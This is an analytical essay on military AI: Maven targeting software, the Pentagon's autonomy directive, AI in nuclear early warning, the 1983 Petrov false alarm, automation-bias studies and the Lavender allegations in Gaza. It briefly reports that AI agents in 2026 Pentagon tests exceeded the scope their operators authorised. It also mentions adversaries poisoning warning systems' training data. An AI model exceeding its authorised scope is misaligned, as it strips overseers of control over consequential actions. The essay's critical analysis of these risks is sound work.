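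Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared and intercepted signals. Its vision models put yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones. Its AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes an aircraft or other platform and a munition for each target. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. If that is accurate, Maven operates at about level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale for choosing an action, and close to full automation in acquiring and analysing information.

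Maven may since have become more autonomous in analysis. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, announced that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence produced and distributed without human involvement, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. A commander who received such a report would be in the loop for the strike, but might be the first person to look at the evidence.

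Maven has spread quickly. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a stable place in the defence budget. The Pentagon official James Mazol told a conference that about 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes its extension to every Marine command under a wider licence. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) dates that licence to 1 October. Many of the new users are probably not involved in strikes. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among Maven's newer uses.

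Officials have published figures on Maven's speed. Whitworth claimed it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

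If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each. But the two figures come from different settings, and the actual rate of attack was much lower. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, so 20 reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have had 28 minutes for each target that was struck. On the first day, when the system reportedly processed 1,000 targets, they would have had just under ten minutes for each. Reviewers also have to look at candidates they reject, and nobody has published how many people checked the targets in Iran or for how long. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show that people lacked the time to check the targets, or that they checked them.

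None of these figures measures accuracy. To support a claim that Maven leads to better decisions, officials would have to show how often it identifies targets correctly, compared with people doing the same job, and how many wrong targets people caught before a strike.

The Pentagon's plans point to more delegation. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new chapter that anticipates a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select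 or strike targets by itself. That can be consistent with the chapter's account of future war, since the official was describing current practice.

The Pentagon has also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. In tests in 2026, AI agents sometimes exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, which suggests that written instructions are a poor way to limit a delegated task. An agent that drafts strike orders shouldn't have the credentials to send them.

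### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a version from November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the original version defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track and prioritise potential targets and point them out to the operator. Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

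The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

Writers disagree about whether the directive covers decision-support software. Annett and Giordano write that it requires human involvement in every operational use of AI, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways think it excludes such software. The directive's stated purpose supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways, since it concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous functions *in weapon systems*, and Maven is command software with no weapon of its own.

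But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes some of the tasks that Maven performs. If a missile battery contained software that ranked targets for its crew, the directive would apply to it. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms also defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment they need, and a lawyer could argue that targeting software counts as related equipment. So the claim that decision support falls outside the directive holds for stand-alone software but weakens the more closely the software is tied to a particular weapon.

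Bringing Maven under the directive as a semi-autonomous system might change less than Maven's critics hope. It would have to meet the requirements on testing and human judgement, but the special senior review is for autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead propose new rules that would make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and require people to review every such target carefully at each stage. The rules would also require logs of how the system reached its outputs, and a legal review of the software as a means of warfare. Careful review at every stage would probably slow down a system that can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, and this is partly intended.

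Much of the Pentagon's AI-specific guidance is voluntary. A 2021 memo lists six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring, but does not have the force of a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of ten AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The projects included tools to identify targets and improve tactical decisions. Officials on four projects told the auditors that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the tenets across the Pentagon had filled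 three of its ten posts.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for keeping the existing categories, which people routinely confuse, but defining them more tightly.

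### Why "AI" is too broad a word

The CSIS report proposes that the new definition treat the whole chain of software, from fusing sensor data to selecting targets and deciding when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Wood and colleagues instead want people to judge each kind of system by its own task.

Their examples show why. Clearview AI sells facial recognition software, so it matters greatly whether the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Primer's software transcribes and summarises intercepted radio speech. A speaker's appearance is irrelevant to it, but it might flag a harmless local expression as a threat. For the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can capture targets automatically, the main question is reliability. Wood and colleagues point out that its 800,000 training images would make less than ten hours of film. Film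 length is a poor measure because well-chosen training images differ from one another far more than successive film frames do, but they are right to ask whether the training was sufficient.

Wood and colleagues also distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, such as Lavender, which Israel has used to score people in Gaza. Someone who relies on a translation still has to decide whether to attack, while someone who accepts a nomination may have handed over most of that decision. They admit that both kinds can make the same mistake with equally severe results, since a mistranslated call can also get the wrong person killed.

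Some problems affect nearly all of these systems. An adversary can plant false data in a translation tool as well as in a targeting tool. But even if laws need general categories, a rule can be general without covering everything called AI. It could apply to any software that ranks targets, whether it uses a neural network or a list of rules. Even a product name may be too broad. A rule for "Maven" would now cover budget data as well as air strikes.

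CSIS is right that errors pass from one component to the next, which a system-by-system approach can miss. Inspectors could test and approve the detection, fusion and ranking software separately without discovering that the combined system would count a rumour twice, once from a telephone call and once from a social-media post.

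## AI in nuclear warning and command

A decision to use nuclear weapons would also follow many steps carried out by software and people, some of which have been automated since the 1950s. The American Semi-Automatic Ground Environment gathered data from hundreds of radars, matched up the tracks of approaching bombers and directed interceptors towards them. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, count it as artificial intelligence by the standards of its day.

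In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. This is surprising because missile warning already relies on rule-based AI, and SIPRI (2024) reports that automated systems also transmit launch orders. Most of the disagreement is probably about the word "AI". Shanahan seems to have meant machine learning. A tester can trace each output of a rule-based program to a particular rule, but tracing the outputs of a machine learning system is much harder.

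Even on that reading, his statement looks too strong. In 2025 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress it saw opportunities to move towards "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Mishra and Reiner quote this and contrast it with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly. Telling Congress about an opportunity does not mean that a working system exists or is close.

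### Uses by function

Strategic early warning detects signs that a rival is preparing to attack, and tactical early warning detects weapons already on the way. The other functions of nuclear warning and command are intelligence, planning (including the choice of targets and routes), communications, and the authorisation and execution of a launch.

McDonnell and colleagues looked for AI in each function in the United States, Russia and China, using open sources in three languages up to 2022. They graded their findings using American intelligence agencies' terms for probability, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) collected what officials and experts in those three countries, as well as in Britain and France, hope to get from AI, which is evidence of interest more than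 of use. The table combines McDonnell and colleagues' findings with examples SIPRI gave in 2024, so some of the plans may have changed since.

| Function | In use | Planned or under study | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | US: rule-based software combines data from many sensors. Russia: software models the political and military situation | Russia: AI in missile-warning radars. India: deep learning in radar. China: about even odds of some programme | Good for the US, official claims for Russia, inference for China |
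| Intelligence | US: machine learning on underwater drones detects threats. France: commercial software analyses satellite images | US, Russia and China: finding mobile targets such as missile launchers. India: 50 surveillance satellites with AI | Good on what states want, poor on how well it works |
| Planning | Russia: automatic retargeting of land-based missiles | US: routes for bombers and cruise missiles. China: models of the effects of nuclear weapons | One detailed source for Russia, mostly inference for the US, state media for China |
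| Communications | US, Russia and China: automatic transmission of orders to nuclear forces | US: machine learning to monitor and protect networks | Fairly good for the older automation, thin for machine learning |
| Authorisation and execution | No known AI that authorises a launch. US and Russia: automatic guidance of cruise missiles in flight | Russia: Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. North Korea: AI in nuclear torpedoes | Leaders' own statements about the weapons, secrecy about almost everything else |

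Some of the grades have less evidence behind them than a reader might assume. McDonnell and colleagues think it likely that the United States is pursuing AI to plan bomber routes, but their main source is a RAND paper from 1993. They also think it likely that the United States is exploring faked voices of enemy leaders to disrupt enemy nuclear command, and for this they cite an American programme of the 1970s. They found no direct evidence on Chinese early warning in credible Chinese sources, so they inferred the even odds from Chinese commentary on American spending and from the Chinese military's criticism of its own warning systems.

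The best-documented uses are old and simple. For Russian missile retargeting, McDonnell and colleagues rely on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, which describes launchers that store several flight plans. The system only looks up plans that planners have already prepared. Headquarters sends a plan's number, and the missile switches to that plan within 10 to 15 seconds.

Russia's Perimeter system, which reportedly automates parts of a retaliatory strike, is the nearest thing to an exception on authorisation. AI in execution raises a different problem because it operates after the decision to launch. If it fails, a nuclear weapon may miss or never arrive. McDonnell and colleagues point out that this could also be very dangerous, because the intended victim would learn that its enemy was willing to use nuclear weapons but had failed, and might strike before the enemy could try again.

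Machine learning may spread slowly in nuclear warning and command. SIPRI reports that researchers at the Russian defence ministry regard the opacity and fragility of current models as a major obstacle to using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese defence experts have similar doubts about their own military's AI. Connecting large models to old command systems would also probably require extensive changes to those systems. But Saltini found that all five states she studied feared a rival would adopt advanced AI first, and that fear could outweigh much of their caution.

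### Ordinary networks that feed nuclear decisions

Machine learning can affect nuclear decisions even if it is kept out of every system in the table. Suppose a vision model counts forty of a rival's missile launchers outside their garrisons, but twenty of them are fuel lorries. A language model condenses this result and a dozen other reports into a page. An analyst reads the page and writes in the president's briefing that the rival is dispersing its forces. If a missile-warning alarm sounds that night, the president will already half expect it. No AI is part of the launch chain in this example, so official pledges of human control over launches would not have prevented the mistake.

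Shanahan worries most about cases where the people at the end of the process don't know that AI was used at the start. He wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI was used in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would help an official decide which claims to check, but it would help less once nearly every assessment carried the same label, which may happen soon given how many people already use Maven. A label would be more useful if it identified which claims came from the model and the evidence behind them.

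Errors can also arise when two systems interact, even if each works roughly as intended. McDonnell and colleagues imagine one AI that looks for changes in a rival's force movements and another that combines such reports into a strategic warning. If the first gives too much weight to a routine fluctuation, the second may pass it on as one of several signs of attack. In another of their examples, a headquarters loses contact with some of its warning sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or the start of an attack, and an AI that flagged it as an attack could push a leader towards escalation.

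### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko gave a false alert that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide whether to report an attack.

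According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), Petrov doubted the alert for two reasons. He thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He decided that the alert was probably false and did not report an incoming attack. Oko had in fact mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

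*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes Oko as partly automated and uses the case to illustrate the danger of relying on immature systems. Oko was designed to recognise the light of a missile launch and had no information about an attacker's aims. It therefore could not take into account that the United States had more than a thousand land-based missiles, or that an attack with five would have left most of the Soviet arsenal able to reply. Unlike Petrov, it also did not consider its own short record. A longer memory of sensor readings might eventually have helped it distinguish sunlight from a launch, but would not have given it any information about why a country might start a war.

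Petrov's reasoning was sound, but his conclusion wasn't certain, because an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts and send the rest later. Soviet engineers could also have written his first reason into the software as a rule to treat very small attacks as suspect, though an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it. The case shows that nobody had given this machine the information, and that someone on duty had it and was willing to act on it. It doesn't show that machines can never make this kind of judgement.

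Messmer credits Petrov with saving the world from nuclear escalation. This may overstate his role, since his superiors could also have doubted the alert. It is also hard to know how many other officers would have done the same, and a warning system should not depend on which officer is on duty.

### How likely an alarm is to be true

Petrov's problem has a mathematical form. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, d the chance that the system detects an attack if there is one, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

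dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days, or about once in three years. If the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100,000, ten million days would contain 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 10,100 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real.

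Now suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100. Ten thousand such days would contain 100 attacks. The system would again detect 99 of them, but it would give only about ten false alarms. An alarm would now mean an attack about 91 per cent of the time, even though the system and its signal had not changed.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarm rate per day | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
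|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |

All these figures are illustrative. Real false alarm rates are secret, and nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, because no state has ever attacked another nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons. Any estimate of that chance has to come from a political judgement about the rival's intentions. An adviser who put it at 1 in 1,000 would think an alarm was as likely to be false as real, while one who put it at 1 in 100 would find the same alarm nearly conclusive. Better sensors would not settle which adviser was right about the rival.

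The last row of the table matters because false alarms may become more common in a crisis. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and launch satellites, and damaged or overworked sensors make more mistakes. If the false alarm rate rises tenfold, the chance that a crisis alarm is real falls from 91 to 50 per cent. The same row could also apply to a new system that nobody yet has much reason to trust.

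The number of missiles is further evidence. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while nine false alarms in ten would show that few. Seeing five then cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 90. In the crisis with the reliable system, the odds go from 10 to 1 in favour of an attack to 9 to 1 against, a probability of 10 per cent. With the new and unreliable system, the probability drops to about 1 per cent. Petrov reasoned in the same way, although he could not have known any of these numbers.

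Software might one day also estimate the rival's intentions. McDonnell and colleagues think it almost certain that Russia's National Defence Management Centre already uses AI to model the political and military situation. Such an estimate could be useful, provided it does not rely on the same satellite data as the alarm.

### Little data on attacks

Developers of warning software have plenty of sensor data on rocket launches because states test missiles and launch satellites every year. Rhombus Power, an American company, claims to have alerted government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. If true, this is evidence that software can predict launches, but not that it can distinguish a test from the start of a war.

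Data on attacks and on the crises that might lead to them is missing. According to McDonnell and colleagues, most of the data available for training comes from peacetime competition, and the same action can mean something different in war. In their example, a model trained on peacetime data might treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that had already killed thousands, a side that switched from missiles to cyberattacks might be trying to de-escalate.

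Messmer adds that each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. More data would therefore help less than one might expect, because the Cuban missile crisis may be a poor guide to a crisis between India and Pakistan. SIPRI also notes that states keep their red lines vague on purpose, so a model may search a rival's statements for a rule that the rival has deliberately avoided setting.

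Developers can use simulated data to make up for the lack of data on real attacks, but Saltini doubts how reliable this would be. A simulated attack reflects what its designers think an enemy would do. If they always simulate hundreds of missiles, the model will learn that attacks are large and may dismiss a small one. Testing it on more data from the same simulator will not reveal the mistake. Simulation is much better for physical questions, such as how low-angle sunlight on clouds appears to a satellite, because the physics does not change in response to a new detector, as an enemy's plans can.

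Testing a very low false alarm rate is hard because it takes so long. For an alarm in the peacetime example to be as likely true as false, false alarms would have to be as rare as attacks, at about one in 100,000 days. To be 95 per cent confident that a system met that standard, its operators would have to run it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a single false alarm. They could replay old recordings at high speed, but recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

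### Deception and shared errors

The calculation treats false alarms as accidents spread evenly over time, but an adversary who can cause one would choose when it happens. According to SIPRI, an adversary could corrupt the system's training data or manipulate what its sensors observe once it is in service. An attacker would want to hide real missiles, while a third party who wanted two rivals to fight might prefer to make the system report missiles that do not exist. The third party would do this during a crisis, when leaders would be most likely to believe the warning. SIPRI reports that strengthening a system against such manipulation often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat.

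Operators face a similar trade-off when they set a system's sensitivity. Su and colleagues think that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike, including a conventional one, may lead states to automate faster and more widely. A more sensitive setting would catch more of these attacks but also give more false alarms, which, as the calculation shows, can quickly outnumber the real ones.

The usual protection is a second source. If another system with the same error rates, working independently, also gives an alarm on the peacetime day, the chance of an attack rises from 1 to 91 per cent. But nearly all of that increase depends on the systems being independent. If whatever fooled the first system had a 50 per cent chance of also fooling the second, two alarms would mean an attack only about 2 per cent of the time.

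A satellite and a ground radar are unlikely to make the same mistake about sunlight, but they may well share an error if one AI model interprets the data from both, or if developers trained two models on the same simulated attacks. Combining many sensors into one picture, as the North American system Pathfinder does, can correct the errors of any single sensor. But it can also make it harder for an officer to see that apparent agreement among twenty sources comes from one piece of software. In two tabletop exercises that Saltini describes, participants from all five states stressed the value of separate warning systems that did not rely on the same AI data. A state that adds AI to one warning channel could therefore keep another free of it.

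### The case for AI in early warning

Oko's mistake is also an argument for better software, since a system that recognised sunlight on clouds would not have given the alert. In the peacetime example, cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would reduce false alarms from one about every three years to one every 27. The probability that an alarm was real would rise from 1 to 9 per cent, and in the crisis example from 91 to 99 per cent. This is an improvement overall, but the rare remaining false alarm would be harder to recognise, and the officers on duty would have less experience of false alarms.

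AI could also give leaders more time. McDonnell and colleagues note that at the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, at least 36 hours passed between a U-2 aircraft photographing Soviet forces on the island and senior American officials hearing about the photographs. Analysts had to receive the film, process it and work out what it showed. Image recognition could do much of that work quickly, and warning a day earlier would help leaders far more than a few minutes saved after a launch.

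Once missiles are in the air, the gain is smaller but could still matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, detection and assessment take 8 minutes, and sending an order to the forces takes 7. The leader has 15 minutes to decide. If software halves both delays, the leader has 22.5 minutes. Messmer thinks extra time of this kind could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. But the leader has to get that time, and SIPRI warns that automated capabilities may instead push decision-makers to react faster and so increase the risk of miscalculation.

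McDonnell and colleagues mention a more unusual proposal, from Jaganath Sankaran, for an AI that would generate arguments against the belief that an attack is under way. After an alarm, it might check the sun's angle, announced space launches and the sensor's maintenance record, then list every innocent explanation that fits. Software is well suited to this task because frightened staff may not think of every explanation in ten minutes. It would have to find real evidence each time, or officers would learn to ignore it. It could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. A state with submarines that can retaliate later can accept that risk much more easily than a state whose whole arsenal could be destroyed on the ground.

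McDonnell and colleagues conclude that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk depending on how states use it. Their evidence for the benefits, and for many of the dangers, consists mostly of plausible mechanisms and expert workshops. No nuclear-armed state has published results comparing a warning crew using AI with one using older tools. Better software might also go unused when it mattered most. In Saltini's exercises, many participants turned to traditional systems instead of AI for early warning and data analysis, though younger participants tended to trust AI outputs more.

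## Whether the person who approves can still judge

Petrov could overrule a warning system because he had reason to doubt it and time to think. Rules that require human approval assume that other officers will be in a similar position. Suppose software identifies a lorry as a missile launcher and recommends a strike. To check this, an officer needs a few minutes and some evidence that the software has not already interpreted, such as the original image. She also needs to know which vehicles the software tends to mistake for launchers, and to be able to refuse without damaging her career. If she lacks any of these, her approval may do little to prevent a mistake.

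An officer may find it hard to refuse the software's recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues, following Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, note that she will be blamed if she wrongly overrides the software, but can blame the AI if she accepts a bad recommendation. If a mistaken refusal would harm her nine times as much as a mistaken approval, self-interest would lead her to refuse only when she was more than 90 per cent sure that the software was wrong.

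They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge by the information in front of them, neglect what is missing and stay close to the first answer they see. A user sees the recommended target on the screen but may need an hour to find the reasons to leave it alone. Language models could make this worse. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that users mistake fluent text for considered judgement, and that leaders may then treat the software as responsible for a decision to go to war. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, calls a similar worry about fluent language plausible but finds no study that tested it directly.

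### Time to check

In an eight-hour shift without breaks, a reviewer who receives 100 recommendations has 4.8 minutes for each, and one who receives 1,000 has about 29 seconds.

Suppose that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors when she has 4.8 minutes for each recommendation but only half when she has 29 seconds. If she reviews 100 recommendations at the slower pace, ten are wrong and she approves one of them. At the faster pace she reviews 1,000, of which 100 are wrong, and approves 50 of those, so ten times as many recommendations lead to fifty times as many mistaken approvals. Ten reviewers sharing the 1,000 at the slower pace would have approved only ten wrong ones. These catch rates are invented, but mistaken approvals will grow faster than the number of recommendations wherever reviewers miss a larger share of errors when rushed.

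She could divide her time unequally, spending ten seconds on each of 900 recommendations and 3.3 minutes on each of the other 100. This works if she can tell which 100 need more attention, but she'd probably rely on the same software to identify them.

In the earlier missile-warning example, faster processing gave a leader another 7.5 minutes to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that a leader would get all of that time, because someone has to check the software's output first. If that took an extra eight minutes, the leader would have less time than before. They argue that good test results show how often a system is right but can't establish whether it is right about a particular alarm, and that machine learning can make errors no human observer would make. Crews had to check the older systems too, so only the additional checking would reduce the time gained. How long the additional checking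 would take is unknown.

### When the advice is wrong

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed its testing, and whether it was right.

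Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, those least familiar with AI switched in 19 per cent of cases, those with moderate familiarity in 29 per cent, and the most familiar in 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

But this measure counts a switch that corrected an error the same as one that introduced an error. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when tossing a coin would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who relies on it too much.

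Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished between following right and wrong AI advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough detail to check the advice. Of all cases in those rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when the AI was wrong.

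Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But the public sample also came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI.

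People deferred to the AI much more often when they could not go back to the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had told them it was fallible, agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to guessing. These figures imply that they abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they still had some sense of when they were right.

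Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task as a model of real targeting, and it differs too much from the aircraft test for a strict comparison. Still, a reviewer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as their participants, because she has nothing to check the recommendation against, however long she looks at it.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they do work they know. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on familiar work, while several of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the task. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker in the studies that tested experts on their own work.

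*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a less reassuring experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

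A system in service would presumably make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, but rarer errors could be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 10 to 1 per cent, and its reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch 20 per cent of errors instead of 80. The share of recommendations that are wrong and get through falls from 2 to 0.8 per cent. The upgrade is worth having, but it reduces the errors that get through by a factor of only two and a half, even though the software makes a tenth as many.

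Tiredness affects how well a reviewer judges her own accuracy. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a night shift may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion when she needs one.

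Advice also affects decisions that have no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of them returned to their original answer.

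No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if the result is right, putting a human staff officer between the software and the commander would not make the commander's judgement more independent. The last adviser to speak might have the most influence, whether it was a person or a machine.

### When the advice is right

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe a nearly opposite case from 2003, in which errors by the automated tracking and identification software of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Established practice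 had favoured the automated settings. Telling crews to trust machines less would therefore have been good advice for the Patriot crews but harmful for the crew of the Vincennes.

Psychologists call the refusal of good machine advice *algorithm aversion*. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* tested 57 master's students in computer science on recommendations from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The students tended to disagree with a recommendation when they believed it came from an AI. Those with more security expertise were more likely to agree with the recommendations, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

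Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of cases and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably misleading, because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice and seem to have included people who had agreed with the AI from the start. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 cases. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the AI should have disagreed with the cadets in only about half of these, but the reported total is 516. The study is therefore much better evidence about following wrong advice than about rejecting right advice.

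A measure of a reviewer's performance has to count both the wrong recommendations she approves and the correct ones she rejects. If 90 recommendations out of 100 are correct, a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all ten mistakes but also reject the 90 correct recommendations, which makes the system useless. In air defence, those rejections could let a real attack through.

### The allegations about Gaza

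The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israeli software used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They come mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024. One program, Habsora (the Gospel), mainly identified buildings, and another, Lavender, identified people it classed as probable militants.

Amoroso and colleagues summarise the allegations. Automation reportedly increased target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, only to check that the target was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group.

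The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful.

The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender does, but they may be compatible on the reviews, since the military described what its rules required and the sources described what they said happened. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept. If they are right, commanders made the most important choice before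 any reviewer saw a name, though this would not show that the reviews were thorough.

The reported production rate does not show whether volume or pressure from superiors set the pace of review either. At 100 targets a day, even a single reviewer working eight hours would have 4.8 minutes for each, but that rate was reported for Habsora and the 20-second reviews for Lavender. Outsiders would need to know how many Lavender recommendations each reviewer received in a day. They would also need to know how many recommendations reviewers refused, and what happened to the people Lavender had wrongly marked.

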